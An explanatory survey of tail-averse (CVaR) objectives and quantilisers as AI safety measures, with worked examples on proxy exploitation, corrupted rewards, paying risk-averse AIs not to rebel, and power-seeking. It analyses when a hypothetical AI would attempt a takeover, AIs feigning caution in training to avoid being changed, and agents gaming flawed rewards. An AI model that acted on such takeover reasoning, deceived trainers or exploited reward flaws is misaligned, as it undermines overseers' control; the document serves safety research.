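1. A tail-averse agent chooses among the attainable distributions of outcomes by their CVaR under the proxy. Given the proxy, its choice therefore contains no further information about the true rewards.
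2. Its expected true reward is then the same as if we replaced each outcome's true reward with the best estimate that the proxy allows.
3. An agent that maximised the average of those estimates would do at least as well.
4. The paper's bound applies to that second agent, and the estimates contain no more information than the proxy they come from. If the tail-averse agent is safe, its proxy must therefore meet the same bound.

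The extended bound holds for every α if a policy with the highest CVaR exists and the agent breaks ties by looking only at outcomes. It is no stronger than the original, so anyone who finds the independence assumptions implausible has equal reason to doubt the bound for both agents.

This argument does not apply to a quantiliser, because its choice depends on which policies the base distribution favours. That distribution may contain information about what is safe even if the list of attainable outcomes contains none. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a limit on the agent's policy. They penalise the agent for moving away from a set of policies that need no knowledge of the environment, and prove that some proxy with very little information, combined with some strength of penalty, gives better results than those policies do. The theorem does not quantify the improvement.

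### Could a maximiser of a safer objective be safe?

Someone could accept these arguments and reply that hard optimisation is harmful only when the objective is wrong. If the trading agent's score included the cost of a crash, the fake orders would score −960, and both the ordinary maximiser and the tail-averse agent would choose the researched trade. A maximiser can also be harmless because it has no harmful actions available, like a program that only arranges a school timetable.

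CVaR can be part of a safer objective. If the score includes collisions, for example, a tail-averse driving agent may brake earlier than one that maximises its average score, because CVaR gives rare collisions more weight. But choosing a smaller α does not make the agent account for harms that the designers left out of the score.

The reply is less reassuring if a good enough score is hard to write. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually correct any particular failure once they know about it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* similarly suggested that defining "safe" for a satisficer is probably as hard as writing a safe utility function. Neither argument rules out a safe score for a narrow task, where designers may be able to check most of what the agent can do.

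Marklund and colleagues also suggest that the agent could keep learning what its designers want as it works, by asking them about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem does not apply to such an agent, because its objective is no longer fixed. An agent that is unsure about its objective could also apply CVaR to that uncertainty, scoring each policy by how it does under the least favourable plausible rewards. A harm that the designers forgot to specify could then lower a policy's score, if at least one of those rewards penalises it.

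## When does tail aversion make behaviour less extreme?

CVaR lowers a policy's score only for bad possibilities that the agent considers, so its protection depends on which possibilities are included. In the usual CVaR objective, these are the policy's random outcomes. Designers can also take the worst fraction over possible mistakes in the agent's model of the world, or over competing accounts of what they want.

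### Random outcomes

Suppose an agent can stake all its money, up to ten times in a row, on a bet that doubles it with probability 60% and loses it otherwise. Each bet raises the agent's expected wealth by a fifth, so an agent that maximises expected profit accepts all ten. Its expected final wealth is 6.2 times its starting wealth, but it has a 0.6% chance of winning every bet and ending with 1,024 times its starting wealth, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. A tail-averse agent with α = 0.05 refuses the first bet, because it would lose everything in all of the worst 5% of outcomes.

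CVaR needs no base distribution to prevent the maximiser's behaviour, which most people would call extreme. But it works only if the agent's model includes the danger and the score reflects it.

A language model's reward depends partly on which prompt a user happens to send. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses risk-averse training to improve answers to difficult prompts. The resulting model earned a higher average reward than the alternatives on the least favourable prompts. If the reward model gives a bad answer a high reward, this training would not correct it, because the answer would not be among the low-reward cases that the training targets.

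### Errors in the agent's model

The dual form of CVaR implies that tail aversion partly protects an agent whose model underestimates the chance of a crash. Suppose a short route is worth 10 and a long one 5, a crash costs 1,000, and the agent's model gives the short route a 0.1% chance of a crash. The short route's average is 9, so an ordinary maximiser takes it. At α = 0.05, the short route's CVaR is −10, the average it would have if crashes were twenty times as likely as the model implies. The tail-averse agent therefore takes the long route, which is better on average if the true chance of a crash is above 0.5%.

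*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) gives an exact version of this protection for tasks with many steps. A policy's CVaR at level α equals the lowest average return that an adversary can produce by multiplying the transition probabilities in the agent's model by factors of its choice. The factors may depend on what has happened so far, but the changed probabilities must still add up to 1 at each step, and the product of the factors along any complete run may not exceed 1/α.

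The proof uses the fact that the probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. If the adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor, it multiplies the run's probability by the product of those factors, which is at most 1/α. Conversely, any reweighting of complete runs under that cap can be split into factors for the separate steps. The adversary therefore has exactly the same power as the one in the dual form of CVaR, which reweights complete returns.

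Because the limit applies to the whole run, an adversary that makes an early accident twenty times as likely can't also make later accidents in that run more likely. Dynamic CVaR is so pessimistic because it applies the limit afresh at each step, which lets the adversary raise the probability of an accident twentyfold every time.

Because the limit is shared, a given α also protects against smaller errors per step as the task gets longer. At α = 0.05, the product may be at most 20. Over 20 steps, this allows for every transition being up to 16% more likely than the agent thinks. Over 100 steps, it allows for only 3%. To protect against a fixed error at every step, designers would have to lower α steeply as tasks grow longer.

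Another approach does not require the agent's model to be nearly right. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study a decision maker who receives a set of possible answers instead of a single prediction, such as the diagnoses that have not been ruled out for a patient. The set must include the true answer in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. They prove that the best way to maximise value-at-risk is to take the action with the highest worst-case utility across a well-chosen set of this kind.

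Suppose a patient has a virus with probability 90%, a bacterial infection with probability 7% and a rare disease with probability 3%. Rest is worth 10, 2 and 0 in the three cases, and antibiotics are worth 8, 8 and 0. Rest has the higher average, 9.1 against 7.8. At α = 0.05 the set can leave out the rare disease. The worst remaining case is worth 2 with rest and 8 with antibiotics, so the cautious doctor prescribes antibiotics.

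The method can build its sets from past cases and any predictive model, even a poor one. Kiyani and colleagues guarantee the result if new cases come from the same source as the past ones. But their agent maximises VaR, so it ignores how bad the outcomes outside the set are. It would prescribe the antibiotics even if they were deadly to patients with the rare disease. For a CVaR agent, those deaths would make up more than half the weight of the tail.

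### Uncertainty about what the designers want

Tail aversion comes closest to addressing hidden harms when the tail is taken over possible reward functions. In imitation learning, an agent works out what to do by watching people perform a task. Many reward functions may explain the same demonstrations, especially if the demonstrations don't cover unusual situations. Bayesian methods give each candidate a probability, and these probabilities form the posterior, which represents the agent's remaining uncertainty about what people want.

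Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed choosing the policy that maximises

λ · E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR at level α of ρ(π, R)

Here ρ(π, R) is the average return of policy π if R is the true reward function, and both E and CVaR apply to the posterior over R. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent maximises its average return across all the reward functions, and at λ = 0 it maximises its average return across only the worst fraction α of them.

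We can apply this to the trading example. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that only profit matters and gives a 2% probability to a reward function that also charges 1,000 for a crash. The averages over the day's luck are as before:

| Plan | If only profit matters (98%) | If crashes count (2%) | Average | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One volatile share | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Researched trade | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
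| Fake orders | 40 | −960 | 20 | −360 |

An agent that maximises the average still sends the fake orders, because a 2% chance that they are terrible does not outweigh the profit. The tail-averse agent makes the researched trade, and would do so at any λ up to about 0.97. The volatile share is no longer penalised for its volatility, because the tail consists of reward functions rather than days on the market.

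The average-maximiser rejects the fake orders only if it gives the second reward function a probability above 3%, whereas the tail-averse agent's threshold is 0.15%. In this example, CVaR lowers the threshold by a factor of 1/α, which is 20. The tail-averse agent still sends the orders if it gives the second reward function a probability of only 0.1%.

Earlier methods mostly either ignored this uncertainty or planned for the worst possible reward function, which can make an agent too timid to be useful. Brown, Niekum and Petrik reported that changing λ moved their agent between these two kinds of behaviour, and that it outperformed both risk-neutral and risk-sensitive methods of learning rewards from demonstrations. Their algorithm used linear programming, which suits tasks with a limited number of situations. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown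 and colleagues, 2021) extended it to continuous tasks by training the policy step by step. The resulting agent did better than standard imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous, because it hedged between the possible reward functions instead of committing to one.

Hedging can also steer an agent away from ordinary behaviour. Suppose the posterior gives 0.2% probability to a mistaken reward function that subtracts 1,000 for a researched trade. The CVaR of that harmless plan falls from 10 to −30, so the agent buys the volatile share instead, though it still avoids the fake orders. The objective favours actions that no plausible reward function penalises heavily, and these are familiar actions only if the posterior was learned well.

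### Disagreement between reward signals

Developers of language models often score an answer by several criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and tone. They usually average the scores, so a high score for clarity can make up for a dangerous omission. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) calls this "constraint neglect" and replaces the average with a soft minimum, which gives more weight to the lowest scores.

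The method first puts each score on a common scale, by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. If an answer has M such scores Z₁, …, Z_M, its combined score is

−(1/k) · ln[(1/M) · Σ exp(−k Zⱼ)]

As k approaches 0, the formula approaches the average score, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest single score. For example, an answer that scores 1, 1, 1 and −2 on four criteria has the same average as one that scores 0.25 on all of them. The uneven answer gets −0.25 at k = 0.5 and −1.31 at k = 2, while the even answer stays at 0.25. For small k, the formula is roughly the average minus k/2 times the variance of the scores. It is related to CVaR but differs in that it penalises low scores smoothly, with no cut-off.

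They trained models of three sizes on medical questions, with a language model judging each answer on 5 to 17 criteria. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions, and repeated each training run five times. At its best point in training, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.254 with the soft minimum and 0.207 with the average of the same scores. The gap was much wider at the end of training, 0.217 compared with 0.042, because the model trained on averages had deteriorated badly.

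At 7 billion parameters, a simpler method in which the judge gave one overall mark did slightly better than the soft minimum (0.160 against 0.152). In single runs at that size, the soft minimum improved accuracy and completeness but made communication somewhat worse. The researchers chose k using the same kind of task they reported results on, so other tasks may benefit less.

A low score can also come from a faulty judge. To test this, Montero and colleagues corrupted one criterion so that its labels were random half the time. The hard minimum gave that criterion about 2.1 times its equal share of influence, and the soft minimum gave it about 1.2 times. The soft minimum is therefore slightly more sensitive to noise than an average, but far less sensitive than the hard minimum.

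### Harms that no hypothesis contains

If none of the reward functions in the trading example penalised a crash, the fake orders would be worth 40 under all of them, so their CVaR would be 40 at any α. Similarly, scoring a medical answer on seventeen criteria will not reveal a danger that none of them covers.

The reward functions in the posterior are usually combinations of features that designers have chosen, such as distance travelled or damage to property. If they include a feature for market crashes but no demonstration comes near one, the demonstrations give little evidence about how heavily to penalise crashes. A sensible posterior then keeps some reward functions that penalise crashes heavily, and the tail-averse agent avoids crashes. If the designers never thought of crashes, no reward function includes a penalty for them. CVaR over rewards is therefore useful when designers can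 name a possible harm but do not know how much it matters.

### Risk aversion about resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Thornley and MacAskill, makes a further proposal that does not depend on listing harms. It concerns an AI system that has picked up a goal its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips, and might rebel to pursue it. Such an AI currently has little to lose from a failed rebellion. Developers could change that by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money on its own goals, within limits. But if the AI maximised its expected resources and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling.

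An AI that values each extra unit of resources less than the last would accept far less. Risk-averse reinforcement learning aims to make an agent cautious about its return, but this would not be enough, because such an agent can still be willing to gamble for money or computing power. Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be cautious about resources because resources are useful for almost any goal, including unintended ones.

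Their recommended utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars and α measures risk aversion. (This α is unrelated to CVaR's tail level.) With α = 0.01, $0 has a utility of 0, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $394 has a utility of 0.98, and no amount has a utility above 1. The AI would choose a certain $40, with a utility of 0.33, over a 50% chance of $100, with an expected utility of 0.32.

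Suppose the AI now has to choose between a rebellion with a 50% chance of success and a salary it believes it has a 51% chance of receiving. The rebellion is worth at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, however large the prize. The salary is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), where x is the amount. This exceeds 0.5 when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $394. If the AI values money a year away 10% less than money now, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

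An agent that maximised the CVaR of its wealth at a tail level of 0.1 would respond differently. Both options leave it with nothing far more than 10% of the time, so both have a CVaR of 0 and no salary could sway it. If the rebellion had only a 5% chance of failure, its CVaR would be half the prize. No modest salary could match that, because the cap on what a tail-averse agent values rises with what it can achieve, whereas the cap in Thornley and MacAskill's utility function is fixed.

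They also reject rank-dependent rules, the family that includes CVaR, because these violate the standard axioms of expected utility. An agent that violates these axioms may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, and might revise its preferences once it noticed. Their function satisfies the axioms, and an AI with it makes the same choices about a given gamble whether it already owns $1 or $1 million.

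More risk aversion can make an AI less safe. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394. At α = 0.01 it would work, because the theft has an expected utility of only 0.09. With a much higher α, $10 would be nearly as good as any larger sum, so it would steal. An AI with α = 0.000001 is nearly risk-neutral for gambles of around $1,000, but $3.94 million would still keep it from the same rebellion.

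Every extra dollar still has some value, so the function gives the AI no reason to refuse a profitable crime that carries no risk. The fake orders, which bring in the same sum every time, would still rank first among the five trading plans. The proposal protects against large, uncertain bids for power, but other methods are needed to deal with hidden harms in general.

### Does the caution carry over to high stakes?

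Developers cannot train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution extended to enormous ones. One suggested method offers the AI choices, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, and rewards the choice that the target utility function favours. Another keeps ordinary training but gives the AI an amount calculated from its reward at each step. The formula ensures that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility of money.

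Kristina Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first part of this hope in *Out-of-distribution generalization of risk aversion in language models*. According to Forethought's summary, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over "substantially (though imperfectly)" to astronomically high stakes, across several training methods. The models had around 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

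These results show that a model can extend a pattern of answers to much larger sums. They are weaker evidence about an AI that already has an ambitious goal of its own, since it could give cautious answers in training to avoid being changed. Thornley and MacAskill consider this a serious danger, but argue that an AI may learn risk aversion before it starts to pretend, because risk aversion is simple to learn. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as cautious. Their argument is speculative because it is unknown how early an AI would start to pretend.

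### Still a maximiser

Critics of the proposal object that an AI with this utility function is still a maximiser, and that training it to avoid risk will make it work to remove risk. People who might stop paying it, shut it down or build a rival are sources of risk, and taking control from them could look like the most thorough precaution. A tail-averse agent has a similar incentive to sacrifice a lot for reliability.

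The function makes the AI extremely averse to bad outcomes. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, with each red paperclip cancelling a blue one. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. It seems that such an AI would seize control if that made a catastrophe less likely.

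They accept that the AI maximises, but reply that a takeover attempt is itself a gamble. In their example, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips. A rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and preventing the catastrophe, so rebelling reduces the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20% but gives the AI a 51% chance of a payment that buys 394 blue paperclips.

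The AI still does better by cooperating. With this function, 394 extra paperclips remove about 98% of the badness of any outcome, however bad. Cooperating gives the AI a 10.2% chance of being paid in a world where the catastrophe happens, and 98% of 10.2% is just over 10%. The AI therefore prefers a slightly higher chance of softening the catastrophe to a slightly lower chance of preventing it entirely. The margin is thin because the example sets the payment at almost exactly the minimum, and a larger payment would widen it.

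This result holds only if the AI is paid, and can spend the money, in the worlds where the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe is the collapse of the company that pays it, the payment doesn't make that outcome any better for the AI. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge this condition when they discuss obedience. An AI with a 90% chance of being paid and spending the money in a catastrophe would follow instructions that raised the risk of catastrophe about tenfold. With a 50% chance, it would accept only a doubling of the risk.

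The effect also depends on what the AI counts as a catastrophe. If it cared only about human welfare, they write, it might refuse a very beneficial project because of a tiny risk of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. They prefer AIs that aim to follow instructions within limits, for which the worst outcomes would be serious acts of disobedience. The objection is partly right here, because risk aversion moderates an AI only if moderate behaviour is the best way to avoid the outcomes it ranks worst.

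Critics also point out that small risks add up. A company might have only a slight chance of failing to pay in any given month, but over decades a failure becomes likely, whereas an escape is risky only once. The reply is that the AI cares mostly about its next few hundred dollars. If it earns $10 a day, it needs about 40 days to earn the next $400, and an escape attempt would put that money at risk immediately.

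### When success is nearly certain

All these replies assume that a takeover might well fail. The formula for the salary shows what happens as that assumption weakens. If s is the AI's chance of taking over and p its chance of being paid for cooperating, the smallest sufficient payment at α = 0.01 is −100 × ln(1 − s/p) dollars. With p at 99%, it grows as follows:

| Chance of successful takeover | Payment needed by the risk-averse AI | Payment needed by an AI that maximises expected resources |
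|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 | 10% of the universe |
| 50% | $70 | 51% of the universe |
| 90% | $240 | 91% of the universe |
| 98% | $460 | 99% of the universe |
| 99% or more | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

The payment needed to deter the AI from attempting a takeover stays small until the takeover is about as likely to succeed as the payment is to arrive. After that, no payment is large enough, because takeover is the safer option and the AI's risk aversion favours it. Developers can raise this threshold by making payment more certain, but not enough to deter an AI that is almost certain to succeed.

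Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that their condition fails for extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals earlier, with AIs that still doubt they would succeed, and to pay them to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe. Even a very capable AI can have such doubts, since an apparent opportunity might be a test.

Some critics suspect that risk aversion would only delay an AI's takeover attempt until it was likely to succeed. A risk-neutral AI might try too early and fail, and its failure would be a more convincing warning than anything an AI revealed for pay. Supporters answer that waiting for such a warning means accepting a real chance that the early attempt succeeds, and that useful work from paid AIs is worth more than the warning.

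The calculation also changes if the AI expects competition. Suppose it believes another AI may soon seize power and end all payments, leaving it with a 45% chance of being paid. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success would then be its most reliable option, and no salary, however large, would prevent it.

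## When does a quantiliser work, and when does it stay extreme?

Risk aversion stops restraining an AI once a takeover is its safest option. A quantiliser's limit depends on how common an action is under the base distribution γ, not on how safe the action is for the agent. The agent can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. How well this limit protects the designers depends on what the proxy utility leaves out, what γ contains and how many choices the agent makes.

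### When quantilising has the best guarantee

Taylor's proof assumes that the proxy utility U may leave out harms but never benefits. Carey also considers proxies that leave out benefits. The designers know that the net hidden harm under γ averages at most k, and the agent that can promise them the most depends on what else they know:

| What the designers know | Agent with the best guarantee | Guaranteed worth |
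|---|---|---|
| No action has a hidden benefit above b | Quantiliser, with the best q | Its expected U − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| No action has a hidden harm above c | Maximiser or imitator, whichever promises more | Highest U − c, or average U under γ − k |
| Neither | Imitator | Average U under γ − k |

The trading example shows why quantilising does badly if only the harm has a limit. Suppose no plan has a hidden harm above 5 and k is 1. The maximiser is guaranteed 40 − 5 = 35 and the imitator 3.6 − 1 = 2.6. The 0.1-quantiliser is guaranteed only 9.3 − 5 = 4.3, because every plan it uses could have the full hidden harm of 5. A hidden benefit of 2 on the bonds, which the quantiliser never buys, would keep the average under γ within the limit. If the possible harm were 1,000, the imitator would have the best guarantee.

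If benefits and harms are both unlimited, any departure from γ can be ruinous. Suppose the bonds have a hidden benefit of 1 and the researched trade a hidden harm of 12. These cancel out under γ, since 0.6 × 1 = 0.05 × 12, but they give the 0.1-quantiliser an average loss of 6. Multiplying both by a thousand leaves the imitator's average unchanged and raises the quantiliser's average loss to 6,000.

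In a forum post, Carey argued that a fully general, autonomous agent belongs in the last row, since its actions could have enormous unrecorded effects, good or bad. Quantilisation would then suit only narrower tasks, where people can convey everything important through the score or their demonstrations, the agent doesn't make large unseen benefits rarer, and doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

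### Three small experiments

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that the agent could exploit:

| Task | Proxy | True aim | Recorded human runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Distance to the right at each moment | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Keep going and move forward | 3,835 |
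| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Maximisers trained on the three proxies exploited all of them. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball so that it bounced indefinitely. The quantilisers were neural networks that learned to copy the best-scoring runs, with q from 0.5 to 0.01. Their true performance was better than the maximisers' in all three tasks, over five repetitions.

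Quantilisers compare less favourably with imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, a network that copied all the runs did somewhat better than the quantilisers. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and larger values of q brought no substantial improvement. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but this is true only of the maximisers. The quantilisers' advantage over the maximisers may come mostly from copying people at all.

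The results also don't match the theory. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball of the three tasks, because trapping the ball there can only lower the true score, yet quantilising did not help in that game. Carey attributes the success in Hopper to the demonstrations, since the runs with the most forward lean were also better by the true measure. The amount of data may matter too, since the top 1% contains about 38 runs in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

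### Quantilising when the reward signal is faulty

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some situations. One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward, so a maximiser would stand in the shower all day.

This quantiliser uses no human demonstrations. It explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Its base distribution is therefore uniform over states, and its cutoff is a fixed reward rather than a fixed fraction of states.

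Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and good states are plentiful, with at least half of them worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states then pass the threshold. In the worst case, all the corrupt ones pass too and are really worth nothing, which gives

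average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

A higher threshold raises the reward from uncorrupted states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt (f = 0.001), the threshold is about 0.97 and the guaranteed average is about 0.94. Under the same conditions, a maximiser of observed reward can get almost no true reward, and so can an agent that tries to work out which rewards are corrupt.

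Everitt and colleagues tried this in a small grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. They compared the quantiliser with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 100 runs of a million steps. The average true rewards were:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
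|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

All three thresholds should admit the same tiles, since ordinary tiles were worth only 0.1. A random choice among the goals and the corrupt tile would then earn an average of 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goals were close to this, but those with one goal fell well short at the higher thresholds. The results also varied greatly between runs, because a quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays on it, so the average can be good even when some runs fail completely.

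The grid and Carey's tasks are early, small-scale evidence. The grid also shows that a quantiliser's success depends heavily on the ratio of good to corrupt options. For larger tasks, Everitt and colleagues offer only informed guesses. In the CoastRunners boat race, driving in circles scored about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser could probably give up that 20% and choose from a wide range of winning policies.

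### What the agent chooses between

The house robot can reach the shower by many routes. If it quantilised over policies, each route would count as a separate option, and its top slice could consist almost entirely of policies that end with it standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn that sampling among high-reward policies will typically not provide good guarantees.

Their solution is to sort policies by the states that supply their reward. The agent assembles non-overlapping groups of states, each of which can support a high-reward policy, then picks a state at random and follows the policy of its group. This favours policies that earn reward in many states, which are less exposed to any one corrupt state. But the method requires the value of every fixed policy, so they present it for theoretical purposes only. Its guarantee is also weak in tasks where the agent spends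 most of its time travelling between rewards.

Other kinds of randomness can fail for the same reason. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a true reward of almost 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent that usually takes the action with the best observed reward and sometimes acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser that randomises over the two states goes to each half the time.

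### When harm fills the top slice

Randomising among actions does not help if they are all harmful. A quantiliser, by definition, always takes the top-ranked action if that action has a base probability of q or more. This can happen at an ordinary value of q if the harm is common. Suppose sales staff mislead customers in 20% of calls, and those calls bring in the most sales. A 0.1-quantiliser would mislead every customer, even though the harm would be five times what it is under γ, well within the cap of ten.

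Raising q to 0.5 would reduce the share of misleading calls to 40%, which is still twice the human rate. If harmless calls can't score well, the designers have to choose between poor sales and frequent deception, and improving the proxy would help more than adjusting q.

The same thing happens for rare harms when q is very small, as with the fake orders at q = 0.001. A fixed reward threshold carries a similar risk. In the grid, a threshold of 0.95 would admit only the corrupt tile.

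### How much selection a small q allows

A critic on LessWrong argued in 2021 that a q-quantiliser is practically equivalent to a maximiser whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of plans the maximiser can choose from. At q = 0.1, the limit is about 3.3 bits, which is enough to pick one of ten options. At q = 10⁻⁹, it is about 30 bits.

The argument assumes a base distribution in which simple plans are likelier than complicated ones, so that any plan with an n-bit description has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. It then shows that each agent can match the other, apart from a fixed number of extra bits:

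1. The best plan with an n-bit description makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the base distribution. If q is slightly smaller than this, the top slice contains only plans that score at least as well. The quantiliser therefore matches the maximiser.
2. Now list plans in an order set by a random number generator, so that the list is a fair sample of the base distribution. About one plan in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such plan should appear somewhere around position 2ⁿ. Writing down that position takes about n bits. A maximiser that can output it, along with the instructions for the list, therefore matches the quantiliser.

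The critic concluded that quantilisation had failed as a safety idea, because researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with that approach.

Someone in the same discussion replied that the number of bits needed depends on the base distribution. If a humanoid robot's base distribution is random motor commands, nearly every action is twitching on the floor, and making coffee requires an extremely small q. But suppose people operate the robot by joystick and make coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantiliser over their behaviour would do better than they do, with only two bits of selection. The equivalence then looks reassuring, because two bits are too few to specify an elaborate plan that people would hardly ever carry out.

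In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considers a quantiliser built on a generative model, which produces outputs like those in its training data. Jermyn objects that the quantiliser is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilising also takes a lot of computing power for the advantage it brings, so it might not be competitive even if it were safer at the same level of power.

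However, power and danger need not rise at the same rate. In the trading example, moving from imitation to q = 0.4 adds 2.5 to the expected proxy utility and 1.5 to the expected hidden cost. Moving from q = 0.01 to 0.001 adds 27 to the utility and 900 to the cost. Jermyn's objection is therefore strongest for tasks that people almost never manage, which require a tiny q.

### Power-seeking with a uniform base distribution

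The argument that most goals favour keeping options open also applies to some quantilisers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. As in the earlier case with three outcomes, a maximiser stays alive under four of the six assignments of utilities.

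Now suppose a quantiliser has a uniform base distribution over the three outcomes and q is 0.5. It picks the top-ranked outcome with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Its chance of survival depends on where death ranks:

| Rank of death | Number of assignments | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/3 |
| Second | 2 | 2/3 |
| Third | 2 | 1 |

Survival is again the more likely result in four of the six assignments. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for every q. If one set of options contains n copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements of the utilities favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Gaining power usually opens up more outcomes, so more rearrangements favour seeking it.

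Part of the tendency comes from the base distribution. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so an agent that ignored utility and picked an outcome at random would survive two times out of three. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for agents that minimise their utility.

The theorem does not cover a quantiliser whose base distribution is human behaviour, because that distribution need not give more weight to a group of options just because the group is larger. The theorem also assumes that changing the agent's goal can redirect its decisions, and the cap leaves little room to redirect them towards something people rarely do, such as seizing control. The theorem is therefore mainly an argument against quantilising over a neutral-looking list of possible outcomes.

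### Where a human base distribution comes from

MIRI named strong dependence on the base distribution as a limitation of quantilisers. The obvious way to get a base distribution is to use a model that predicts what a person would do, but an accurate model may assign almost all the probability to one action. That action then fills the top slice, and the quantiliser just imitates the person.

A less accurate model gives more varied predictions, but the variety partly reflects the model's errors. Drawing on many different people would give real variety, although the most harmful among them might supply some of the highest-scoring actions. The person could also vary their behaviour deliberately, but may not know how to do this in a way that helps the agent.

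Designers could instead construct a distribution that gives less weight to actions with a large impact on the world. They would not need human examples, but the guarantee would then depend on how they measure impact. A very harmful action with a small measured impact would start with too much probability, and quantilising could multiply that probability.

### Many choices in a row

MIRI also reported that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, where the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose a market crash requires two unusual orders, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. Human traders place each on one day in a hundred, independently, so they place both on one day in 10,000. If an agent quantilises each choice separately with q = 1/8, it can make each order up to eight times as likely, and the pair up to 64 times as likely. Quantilising once over plans for the whole day,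 with the same q, would make the pair at most eight times as likely.

| Agent | Highest chance of placing both orders |
|---|---|
| Human traders | 0.01% |
| One choice of a plan for the day, q = 1/8 | 0.08% |
| Two separate choices, q = 1/8 each | 0.64% |

Over ten choices, the factor could reach 8¹⁰, or about a billion. To keep the overall cap at eight, the agent would need a q of about 0.81 at each step, so it could discard only roughly the lowest-scoring fifth of actions each time. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this compounding, but it requires a base distribution over plans and a way to search them.

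The problem disappears if each choice has its own hidden cost and the total cost is their sum. Each cost is then at most eight times its base value, and so is the total. But the cost of a crash isn't a sum of separate costs, because each order is harmless without the other.

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control is a response for tasks where the agent moves between a finite number of known states. It assumes that hidden costs attach to states, and compares how much time the agent and a trusted reference policy spend in each one, with later steps counting for less. The agent maximises

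average reward − η × (largest ratio of its time in a state to the reference policy's time there)

Here η (eta) is the highest average hidden cost that the reference policy could have. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time in some state and the agent spends 2%, the ratio is 20. If no state has a higher ratio, the agent subtracts 20η, because in the worst case all of the reference policy's hidden cost comes from that state.

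The trading example fits if "both orders placed" is a separate state. Human traders almost never reach it, so an agent that reached it often would have a very high ratio. If the states record only the latest order, the method cannot detect the combination. Recording more history fixes this but can make the number of states enormous.

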